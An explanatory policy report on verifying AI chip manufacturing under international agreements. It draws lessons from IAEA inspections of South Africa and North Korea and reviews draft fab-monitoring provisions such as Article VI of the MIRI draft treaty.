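A factory could do something similar when the laser marks a new wafer. A guarded device would read each identifier and seal it the same day, months before the wafer was finished. The foundry could still report a good wafer as scrapped or good dies as failures, but it could no longer claim that the wafer had never existed. To avoid the device, it would have to start wafers on a production line that inspectors didn't know about. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*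 that no single technique protects well enough against attacks on chip manufacturing, and they argue for neutral outside verifiers. Such a verifier would help a sealed archive most by watching wafers enter the line and checking that each one gets an entry.

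## How nuclear inspectors tested production records in South Africa and North Korea

Even if a factory seals its archive, someone still has to check whether the entries are true and complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, faced this problem in the early 1990s, when South Africa and North Korea first declared how much nuclear material they had. The plants in both countries had run for years without inspectors watching.

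### Missing uranium and missing chips

The IAEA's basic calculation has the same terms as the chip balance:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. Its books show 520 kg, but it has only 517 kg left, so 3 kg are unaccounted for. Uranium gas, powder and solution are bulk materials, which the plant has to weigh and analyse, and every measurement has an error. According to a glossary entry reproduced in the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, some difference is normal for bulk material, and inspectors compare it with the combined uncertainty of all the measurements. If that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 kg, a gap of 3 kg is unremarkable, so a thief could take 3 kg without causing alarm.

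Items are different because inspectors can count them. If a storage site's records list 520 sealed canisters and inspectors find 517, measurement error can't explain the other three. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, considers any such difference a serious problem because it means that an item has been lost, stolen or misplaced, or that the bookkeeping is poor.

Finished accelerators can be counted individually, so a chip balance should be stricter than a uranium balance. But counting them can't reveal a good die that the foundry recorded as a failure. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can sample a cylinder and measure its contents, whereas a foundry may have destroyed the die before inspectors can test it. Neither balance can reveal wafers or uranium that were never recorded.

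### Fifteen years of records in South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons in July 1991. In October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, which included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), but did not mention the weapons.

Former inspectors recall the South African investigation in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by PNNL, a US government laboratory. They could check the declaration's correctness, meaning that the declared material was really there, by measuring the material. To check its completeness, meaning that nothing had been left out, they had to work out how much highly enriched uranium (HEU) South Africa had ever made.

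All of South Africa's highly enriched uranium (HEU) came from the Y-plant, a pilot plant near Pretoria that started producing HEU in January 1978 and closed in February 1990. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The inspectors asked for more and received the accounting records, data on electricity consumption since 1980 and the history of all transfers and imports, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992).

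The inspectors were lucky that these records existed. The rules required plants to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) gives the plant's dates of operation. Based on those dates, if South Africa had kept only five years of records, the inspectors would have had none for about two-thirds of the months in which the plant made HEU. A foundry that kept records only for the five-year minimum in US export rules would leave a similar gap in the records for an opening stock of accelerators.

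### A discrepancy worth two bombs

The inspectors began with a balance of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a bomb. Natural uranium contains 7.11 grams of it per kilogram. An enrichment plant separates its uranium feed into a product with a higher concentration of uranium-235 and depleted uranium, called tails, with a lower one. Since enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the amounts in the product, the tails and any losses must add up to the amount in the feed.

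The inspectors calculated that the plant should have made more HEU than South Africa had declared. The IAEA did not publish the size of the gap, but Cochran inferred from a South African statement that it was probably between 88 and 105 kg of uranium-235. A gap of that size would have been enough for about two more bombs. Albright (2015) reports in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* that the country's seven bomb cores, including one for an unfinished weapon, contained 385 kg of HEU, or 55 kg each. In a January 1993 report, the US government still expressed "serious questions" about whether South Africa was complying with the treaty, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*.

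The cause was probably the tails. The plant had produced about 371 tonnes of them, with an average of 4.56 grams of uranium-235 per kilogram, but the standard deviation of that average was 0.71 grams:

370,643 kg × 0.71 g per kg ≈ 263 kg of uranium-235

Two standard deviations are 526 kg, at least five times the gap, so the discrepancy was not statistically significant. But an uncertainty that large could also have hidden enough material for about ten bombs, so inspectors could not use the balance to confirm or dispel the suspicion.

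South Africa had measured its HEU carefully but not its tails, because the plant's managers thought the tails were worth little. Published accounts disagree on the number of cylinders of tails. Cochran gives about 600, while Stumpf (1995), then a senior official of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, gives more than 270. They may not have been counting the same set.

A foundry has a similar reason to keep poor records of its rejects once its engineers know why they failed. Inspectors should therefore expect the weakest records for failed dies and scrapped wafers. A foundry could also hide good chips most easily among these rejects.

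### Rebuilding the output day by day

Because the tails were so poorly measured, the inspectors also estimated production from what the plant could have made. They went through thousands of records of the plant's daily condition, including which separation units were working and how much uranium went in and came out. South African scientists explained the unusual chemical losses in the process, and the inspectors subtracted these losses from their estimate.

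The inspector who led this work, identified only as Rich, says elsewhere in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that he did not know the declared amount until he had given his own estimate. This was a valuable precaution because an inspector who knows the expected answer may stop looking for errors once he reaches it. His estimate still depended on South Africa's records and experts.

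The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared HEU. By then the inspectors had also greatly reduced the gap in the uranium-235 balance. *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, attributes this partly to HEU that South Africa had recovered from the plant after closing it. The investigation took 21 months.

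The IAEA called its conclusion "reasonable" given the normal uncertainties of such records, and did not claim to have accounted for every kilogram. Albright reports that later measurements of thousands of waste drums slightly increased the declared stock.

A second enrichment plant, which made reactor fuel, also had a discrepancy. Its operating records for one period showed much more uranium-235 going into the tails store than its accounting records did, and samples from the store confirmed the operating records. The accountants had used nominal values that were wrong, and correcting them removed most of the discrepancy.

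A foundry's accountants could make the same mistake. If they assumed 42 good dies per wafer, they would record 1,008 good dies from 24 wafers, but the true number would be 1,080 if the wafer maps showed an average of 45. Inspectors should generally prefer the wafer maps, because the factory needs them to run its machines.

Outsiders also made fairly good estimates once they had data from the plant. Cochran estimated that South Africa had made the equivalent of 735 kg of HEU enriched to 90%, give or take 53 kg. Albright's later total, 990 kg at an average of 68%, is equivalent to 748 kg at 90%. The two estimates are not fully independent because both rely on South African information, but they differ much less than the estimates of Huawei's output. Cochran had the tonnage of the tails and their average uranium-235 content, which is far better data than outsiders have on a foundry's wafers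 and yield.

### Testing the paper and the serial numbers

If South Africa had forged 15 years of records consistently, the inspectors' calculations would have agreed with the forgery. South Africa did not allow the original records to leave the country, but it let the inspectors take samples. The IAEA gave these to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated the ink and paper. All of them found that the dates on the records were right.

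Rich had never doubted the records, because he thought nobody could fake the personal quirks of the people who kept them. This argument is weaker than the laboratory tests, but it has some force, because a forger would have had to imitate many employees over many years and make their entries agree with the plant's breakdowns and repairs.

Foundry records are mostly digital, so inspectors cannot date the ink, and a forger can give a false file any date. A cryptographic seal could replace the ink test, but it would only show that a file had not changed since the day it was sealed. For files that predate sealing, inspectors could look not for personal quirks but for machine faults, delays and repeated steps that match the maintenance records. Nobody appears to have tested how well this would expose a forged factory log.

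The closest parallel to chip traceability was the inspection of South Africa's nuclear weapons records. After South Africa admitted in March 1993 that it had built the weapons, inspectors examined log books listing the parts of each one. They compared the identification numbers with those on the surviving parts and with lists from the dismantling, and the numbers agreed. But South Africa had no records of how it dismantled its first device, which it had built for a demonstration. It also had no records of the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experiments and regarded as ordinary metal.

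### What South Africa showed and what it hid

South Africa invited the inspectors to go anywhere at any time, "within reason", in Stumpf's words. They visited every place they asked to see, including closed plants and a military firing range. But to protect its suppliers, South Africa withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium, so the inspectors could not use them to check the imports.

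It also concealed the purpose of some sites. In 1992 inspectors visited Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had drilled shafts for a nuclear test. They found a corrugated metal building that officials said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. Stumpf later wrote that South Africa had built a shed like this over one of the shafts in 1987. The inspectors reported no evidence of nuclear testing. This was correct, because South Africa had never carried out the test, but they did not identify the site's purpose.

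The declared quantities still held up after South Africa admitted to the weapons programme. A government can apparently mislead inspectors about what it did with its material and still give them a broadly accurate total. Chip inspectors could therefore accept some secrecy about customers and uses if they could check production. But South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. A government still hiding accelerators would have much less reason to open its archives.

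Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalls spending about four days in a vault with a colleague who could read Afrikaans, comparing the records. Because the weapon designs were secret, only one member of the team, a weapons engineer from the United States, could examine them. A similar rule could let inspectors see a foundry's wafer figures.

Afterwards, the inspectors filled trucks with the weapons records and burned them in the desert, so that nobody could use them to build another bomb. The IAEA then lost most of its own files on the weapons visits. Kelley (2020), the engineer on the team, reports in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that hardly any could be found in 2004, and that a file clerk destroyed some that turned up in 2008. No government had a second copy, because the IAEA had kept the findings from its member states to protect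 the information. A chip inspectorate would need to plan for the loss of its records, because every later count would build on its first.

### The samples from North Korea

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration. The country's reactor at Yongbyon produced plutonium inside the fuel, and a reprocessing plant could separate it chemically for use in weapons. North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990.

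Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant and analysed the traces of plutonium. One form, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium-241, which reprocessing removes. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays within one year, 9% within two and 14% within three. The samples indicated several reprocessing campaigns between 1989 and 1991 rather than one. The plutonium that North Korea presented also did not match the waste supposedly left from separating it.

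The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 for more information and for access to two places where it suspected North Korea had stored waste. North Korea refused to open them. According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), the IAEA could not confirm that the declaration was either correct or complete. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the decision in June.

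Chips have no such clock, and nothing in a die reveals how many others the factory made.

### What 18,822 pages could settle

On 8 May 2008, during talks on ending its nuclear programme, North Korea gave a US delegation 18,822 pages of records from the reactor and the reprocessing plant. They contained daily logs, production notes and receipts going back to 1986, according to the Arms Control Association. The US State Department expected them to cover all three of North Korea's reprocessing campaigns. A week earlier, The Washington Times had reported that North Korea was offering records from 1990 onwards. The four extra years mattered because they included the start of the disputed period.

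Analysts could use the reactor's daily power to estimate how much plutonium it had made. A reactor of this kind produces very roughly a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat, so 300 days at 20 megawatts would give about 6 kg. Analysts could then check whether the reprocessing plant had received a matching amount of fuel and whether its output was plausible. The US government's estimate ranged from about 30 to 50 kg (65 to 110 pounds), so detailed logs could in principle have reduced the uncertainty considerably.

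Sung Kim, the American diplomat who brought back the papers, said they appeared to be a complete set (The Washington Times, 2008). At that point, he could judge only whether dates or types of document were obviously missing. If North Korea had removed 60 days of operation from every log, the logs could still have been consistent with one another, although the reactor would have made about 1.2 kg more plutonium than they showed. Records from these two plants also could not reveal nuclear material from an undeclared plant or prove where the plutonium was by then.

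US officials therefore also wanted samples of the waste. In October 2008 they said that North Korea had agreed to scientific sampling, but North Korea denied this in November, and the talks broke down in December. Without samples, the records were only a more detailed version of North Korea's own account.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) had already concluded that North Korea was hiding the extent of its past production. South Africa gave inspectors fewer reasons for distrust and far more ways to check its records. The two cases differed less in the quality of the records than in the inspectors' opportunity to compare them with other evidence.

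### Nuclear archaeology

Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed checking old production figures against physical traces in the plants. One method uses the permanent parts of a reactor's core. In a reactor like North Korea's, operators replace the fuel many times, but the blocks of graphite around it stay in place. Neutrons turn small impurities in the graphite into other isotopes, some of which last for a very long time. Since neutrons also make the plutonium, inspectors can work backwards:

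1. They take small samples of graphite from different parts of the core.
2. They measure how much of each impurity the neutrons have changed.
3. They calculate the total number of neutrons that passed through each part.
4. They use a computer model of the reactor to calculate the plutonium production.
5. They compare the result with the declared figure.

If an operator had deleted 60 days from the logs, the graphite would still show the effect of those days. The operator could replace the graphite, but that would be a large job and would look suspicious.

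Fetter's other method, for enrichment plants, uses the ratio of two uranium isotopes in a cylinder of tails to determine whether the plant was making reactor fuel or highly enriched uranium when it filled the cylinder. The operator would have to get rid of the tails or tamper with them to hide this.

Both methods require access to the plant, so inspectors can use them to test the declared history of a known plant but not to find a secret one. Neither method works if the operator has destroyed the relevant parts.

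### Trusting an operator's instruments

Inspectors can't always be present, so the IAEA also uses measurements from equipment at the plant, sometimes including the operator's own. Before relying on such data, it has to authenticate them by making sure they come from the right instrument and that nobody has altered or replaced them.

To monitor a scale that weighs uranium cylinders, inspectors first test it with weights they trust. They then copy its signal as close to the sensor as possible, before it reaches the operator's computer, and seal the cable and electronics. A sealed device can sign each reading along with the time and a running number, so that a deleted reading leaves a gap in the numbers. Inspectors still need to return and weigh some cylinders themselves, because a correctly signed reading is useless if the operator has put the wrong cylinder on the scale.

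Inspectors also have to keep their equipment working. In 1993 the IAEA's cameras in North Korea needed new tapes and batteries, and the agency warned that it could lose the continuity of its information. North Korea allowed some maintenance but restricted other inspection work.

In a chip factory, the obvious instruments to use are the machines that already report each wafer they process. Inspectors could run a known number of wafers through a machine, check its counter against that number, and have a sealed device sign each wafer's identifier and time. The device would not need the recipe. All the parts for it exist, but no foundry has publicly reported a trial in which outsiders authenticated its machine data. Foundries would probably worry that a device attached to a machine worth many millions of dollars could leak secrets or interrupt production.

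### What a chip factory leaves behind

A chip factory has no graphite, but it does leave other evidence of its output:

| Evidence | Existing practice | Use for checking total output |
|---|---|---|
| Machine logs and counters | Documented: machines can report every wafer | Suggested |
| Use of masks | Factories need to know which mask made which layer | Suggested |
| Purchases of blank wafers | Ordinary invoices, with a copy at the supplier | Suggested |
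| Chemicals and electricity | Ordinary bills; the IAEA used electricity data in South Africa | Suggested for chips |
| Retained samples | No general practice of keeping samples from every lot | Suggested |

The machine logs are the most promising because they are precise. To hide 100,000 good dies, the invented foundry had to process about 2,400 unrecorded wafers. If each wafer went through 70 exposures in machines that handled 200 wafers an hour, the hidden wafers would take 840 machine hours, or five weeks on one machine. Spread over dozens of machines, this would barely affect how busy each one looked, but accurate counters would still show a total of 168,000 extra exposures. However, a factory can change a number in a machine more easily than it can change the isotopes in a block of graphite, so the reliability of the count depends on how well it is authenticated.

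Mask use would help to show which design the factory had made. Each set of masks prints one design, so an exposure count for an AI processor's masks would give an upper limit on the number of wafers made with that design. Inspectors would have to subtract rework and trials, and they would need to know about every set, because the count would miss wafers printed with an undeclared one. There appears to be no published way to calculate how often a mask has been used from its wear.

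Another company holds a copy of each purchase record, but purchases give only an estimate of production, much like a balance of bulk uranium, rather than an exact count. Factories also use blank wafers to test their machines, and they can clean and reuse some of them. Chemical use varies with the recipe, and much of the electricity goes into air conditioning and cooling, which run even when the factory makes fewer chips. If inspectors could estimate TSMC's quarterly 3-nanometre production of 400,000 wafers to within 3%, the margin would be 12,000 wafers, five times the number the foundry had to hide.

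A foundry could also keep a few dies from every lot, including the scrapped ones, in a sealed store. Inspectors could read their identity numbers, test whether the dies recorded as failures work, and compare their design with the one in the records. For old lots, this would only work if the foundry had kept some dies. The foundry could also leave a lot out of the store, whereas a reactor's graphite is exposed to neutrons whether or not the operator records it.

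## Fab monitoring in draft AI agreements

Inspectors can watch wafers, seal machine data or retest rejected dies only if they can enter the factory, and no international agreement yet gives them the right to enter AI chip factories. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. In their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large AI training runs, and each member would gather its AI chips in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist yet. Article VI of the draft covers chip factories.

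### The text of Article VI

The article is meant to ensure that new AI chips are "immediately tracked and monitored until they are installed in declared CCCs". A CCC, or covered chip cluster, is a connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Monitoring would "start with fabrication" and extend to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), testing, packaging and assembly. The coalition could therefore monitor every company whose counts inspectors need in order to compare the numbers of dies, memory stacks and packages.

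The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Article VI does not mention lot histories, wafer maps or any other factory record, so a government could argue that cameras at the gates were enough. The notes cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving former missile plants. Chips are much easier to carry out than missiles. One person can lift a box of 25 wafers, which has room for 1,500 of the large dies in the invented lot.

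The annex would also have to define an AI chip. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise one by its large HBM capacity and its circuits for multiplying matrices. But a die has no HBM until the packager adds it, and Huawei has a new model without any. Inspectors at the foundry would therefore need to see the design or apply a rule based on die size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that foundries have "significant visibility into chip design", but TSMC seems to have had less than that in the Sophgo case. The paper also suggests independent teardowns, which would not depend on what the foundry knows.

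The article's strongest provision, paragraph 2, requires a factory to stop making AI chips where "tracking and monitoring is not feasible or implemented", until the coalition's technical body approves its monitoring. A foundry that refused to open its records could lose its whole AI business, a far greater threat than the US government made in 2021. But under Article III, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. China could apparently block approval of TSMC's monitoring, and the United States could do the same to SMIC. Either country could also veto a decision to withdraw a factory's approval, even if inspectors found wafers missing.

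### What other proposals would have inspectors do

Scher and Thiergart had already listed "physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs" among their mechanisms. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a factory has the capacity it claims and is "not doing unauthorized production or distribution". Under a separate chain-of-custody mechanism, firms would "document the transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain". These documents could show where a finished wafer went, but not whether the foundry had recorded good dies as failures. Neither mechanism specifically includes wafer maps or lot histories.

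They rate the feasibility of fab inspection as "High" and think it would take less than a year to set up. "High" means only that they know of no major technological hurdle. All their ratings assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of the ratings. The "High" rating is therefore not evidence that TSMC or SMIC would admit inspectors.

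They also say that companies fabricate cutting-edge AI chips in "fewer than 20 facilities". Even if that is right, inspectors would also have to cover packaging and memory plants. It can also be unclear what counts as one facility. SemiAnalysis reports that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's factories, which makes them one continuous production area. Inspectors who monitored only one of these factories could miss the later production steps for wafers that started there.

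Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits, to estimate the most chips it could have made. This estimate can catch wildly false claims, but it is too loose to reveal hidden lots. Suppose a factory has 30 lithography machines, each handling 200 wafers an hour, and every wafer needs 70 exposures. Running nonstop for 90 days, it could process about 185,000 wafers. If it reported 160,000, ordinary stoppages could explain the difference, but so could 25,000 hidden wafers, ten times as many as the invented foundry needed to hide 100,000 good dies. The OECD, which collects data on chip factories, also defines capacity as the maximum number of wafers a plant can process in a month, whatever their yield or die size.

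Wasil and colleagues mention factory records only as a precedent, describing how inspectors of chemical plants tour the site, agree on a plan, inspect the equipment and then review the plant's records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to a traceability record, proposing national production quotas that inspectors would check through "physical audits and secure digital production tracking". A quota would give a foundry a direct reason to understate its output, so the tracking would have to be harder to falsify than today's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates factory monitoring as possible now, but comprehensive production controls only as "near-term".

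*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. By its count, six include some tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections, and only two include both. One of those two is in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The report distinguishes methods that a state can use alone, such as satellites and spies, from those that need the other side's cooperation. Satellites can reveal a new factory, but counting its good dies would almost certainly need cooperation.

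*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes production tracking but not fab inspections, according to the same comparison. One of its goals is to verify that "no actor has hidden AI data centers or large, decentralized collections of AI chips", partly through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues warn that their success depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A foundry would need many accomplices to hide whole lots, but might need only a few to change the software so that it marks 2% of good dies as failures.

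### Two counts and the losses between them

Based on these texts, an inspector would obtain the factory's records, watch wafers enter production and packaged chips come out, compare the two, interview staff, and track the chips to their first owner.

Watching both ends of the process is not enough, as 400 copies of the invented lot show. Inspectors see 10,000 wafers go in and 196,000 working accelerators come out. If every die had worked, there would have been 300,000. The companies' records have to explain the other 104,000:

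| Recorded loss | Dies | Accelerators they could have made |
|---|---|---|
| 400 scrapped wafers | 24,000 | 12,000 |
| Dies that failed the wafer test | 172,800 | 86,400 |
| Packages that failed the final test | 11,200 | 5,600 |
| Total | 208,000 | 104,000 |

If a tenth of the dies recorded as failing the wafer test were good, they would be enough for 8,640 hidden accelerators. Inspectors therefore need both the wafer maps, which show which dies the foundry rejected, and the rejected dies themselves. If a tenth of the rejects worked, retesting 30 at random would give inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one working die. Article V of the MIRI draft, which deals with existing chips, counts a broken or defective AI chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. The annex to Article VI could extend this rule to rejected dies and scrapped wafers.

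Only some of the work needs someone on site all the time:

| Task | Presence needed |
|---|---|
| Watch wafers start | Permanent, by a person or a sealed device, because a wafer that nobody recorded leaves nothing to audit |
| Watch packages leave | Permanent, for the same reason |
| Check and destroy rejects | Periodic, if the plant keeps them under seal between visits |
| Obtain the records | Periodic, if the plant seals each day's data |
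| Compare starts with output | Periodic and lot by lot, because a wafer takes months to finish |
| Interview staff | Periodic, with some visits at short notice |
| Follow chips to their first owner | Documents for every shipment, observers for some |

For the last task, Article V requires 14 days' notice of any transfer and lets inspectors observe it. Chips are hard to monitor remotely during a transfer. One method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a trusted server, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that this reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. IAPS also recommends stricter checks on buyers to expose hidden owners, which would matter most for a front company such as Sophgo.

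### Spies, costs and hidden factories

TSMC's most likely objection is that inspectors could be spies. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan but argue that the alternative is worse. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only the access they need to detect a violation. Scher and Thiergart propose having a small group of experts from each country check chip designs under strict security.

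Limited access works well for counting wafers, because an inspector at the entrance to the production line doesn't need to see the recipes. It works less well for wafer maps, which reveal the yield. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked and that can analyse secret data without revealing them. Their proposal is meant for AI workloads, but such a data centre could also compare a foundry's wafer maps with a packager's records and report only the mismatches.

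SemiAnalysis accuses SMIC of "egregious" sanctions violations. That may give the company another reason to refuse, because its machine logs could show which restricted equipment it used and when. South Africa similarly withheld shipping documents to protect its suppliers. An agreement might have to bar the use of factory records to punish past violations, and the US Congress might not accept that.

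The inspectors' wages would be a minor cost. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. With two posts in each of 20 factories, and an American and a Chinese inspector at each post, the two countries would need 400 people. At $250,000 each, that is $100 million a year, or about 0.1% of the value of three million accelerators at $30,000 each. Covering packaging and memory plants too might double or triple that cost. Lost production could cost far more if inspectors delayed a line or contaminated a clean room. Scher and colleagues expect little disruption for makers of other chips, because AI chips are easy to tell apart. Their fallback is to ban new AI chips, which would cost much more and still require inspectors to check that the factories had stopped.

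A government could also build a factory that inspectors don't know about. Wasil and colleagues name concealed manufacturing as the obvious way to evade fab inspections. Scher and colleagues reply that the supply chain has few suppliers and is hard to copy in secret, since only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that nobody could hide a factory for frontier AI chips today. They expect hiding one to become feasible as AI needs less computing power, but think secret data centres will be a problem sooner because they are smaller.

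These replies are convincing for the best chips but less so for China's. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre-class Ascend dies without EUV machines, so tracking those machines would not reveal a second production line like SMIC's. A government also wouldn't need a secret building if it could run extra lots in a known factory that officially makes phone chips. Article VI accounts for this by covering factories "potentially producing AI chips" as well as those declared to be doing so.

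### When a rival holds the records

The hardest case is a record made under the other side's jurisdiction. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze this case. They assume that controls work and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Scher and colleagues would have the two countries verify compliance in parallel, so that neither has to accept the other's findings. For factories, this means an American team should count wafers at SMIC and a Chinese team at TSMC.

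The two companies would start from very different positions. The table also includes CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the type of memory in HBM stacks:

| | TSMC | SMIC and CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Taiwan | Mainland China |
| Main buyers of AI parts | Foreign designers such as Nvidia and AMD | Huawei and other Chinese companies |
| Other companies with matching records | Designers in the United States, memory makers in South Korea | Mostly companies under the same government |
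| Useful records abroad | Deliveries of dies and memory | Sales of foreign equipment and materials |

Foreign customers make TSMC's records easier to check, though not necessarily for China, which may suspect Nvidia as much as TSMC. Foreign records about SMIC are much weaker evidence, because SMIC's purchases give only a rough idea of its output. American inspectors at SMIC would therefore depend far more on seeing for themselves how many wafers enter production.

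As of 2026, it is unclear whether SMIC, CXMT or the factories linked to Huawei would admit foreign inspectors, and public figures for their AI output are estimates. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The US forecast was 6.89 million B300-equivalents, which presumably refers to American-designed chips, since TSMC makes most of their dies in Taiwan.

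On these numbers, China has more reason than the United States to worry about small errors. If TSMC left 2% of the American chips out of its records, the missing computing power would equal about 138,000 B300s, roughly Huawei's entire output at the top of that range. If SMIC hid 2% of Huawei's chips, the missing computing power would equal fewer than 3,000 B300s. Chinese officials could therefore reasonably demand closer monitoring of TSMC than Americans would need at SMIC, even though more outside records support TSMC's count.

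Taiwan's status makes that demand difficult to meet. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest something similar for chips. But China is not part of that arrangement, and for chips its inspectors would be the ones who most needed access. They might have to enter TSMC's factories as staff of the coalition's technical body, so that the Chinese and Taiwanese governments would not have to deal with each other directly.

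### Chips from before the agreement

Inspectors can monitor future chip production, but they can't observe the production of chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips must be found too, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total becomes. Article V of their draft agreement would give countries 120 days to register every covered cluster.

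Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million AI chips exist, 15.7 million of which it traced to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace all but roughly a million, which they treat as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. But if the total is 5% too low, the calculation leaves out another million chips. Checking a foundry's archive could correct the total, which tracing owners can't do.

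TSMC's archive would also help account for much of the stock in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. The archive should include records of the dies in smuggled Nvidia chips, the dies in legal imports from Nvidia, and the dies Huawei obtained through Sophgo.

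The best evidence for dies from SMIC would be an archive that the Chinese government could have altered. Cankaya values TSMC's record because neither the United States nor China controls the company, but the United States has no comparable source for SMIC's past output. It could ask for the oldest backups, interview former employees and compare the archive with foreign suppliers' sales. It would still have to accept a wider margin of error than for chips made after inspectors arrived.

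The register in Article V would also need identifiers that inspectors can match to fab records. The draft calls for "serial or other unique identifiers where available". If a data centre registered the serial numbers on its circuit boards while TSMC's archive listed ECIDs, inspectors could not match the two without records from the packager and the designer. A country that wanted to hide chips could also claim that its identifiers were not available. A stricter text would require the ECID of every chip that has a readable one.

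Article V covers chips in clusters and Article VI covers newly produced ones, but neither clearly requires a count of unpackaged dies, memory stacks and half-finished wafers on the first day. If wafers take three months to finish, a factory that starts 10,000 a quarter has about 10,000 on its line when inspectors arrive, and no outsider has seen any of them started. Huawei's stockpile from TSMC was larger, at an estimated 2 million to 2.9 million dies. Inspectors would have to count such stocks before counting new wafers, because a packager could otherwise turn undeclared dies into accelerators and claim the accelerators were made before the agreement.
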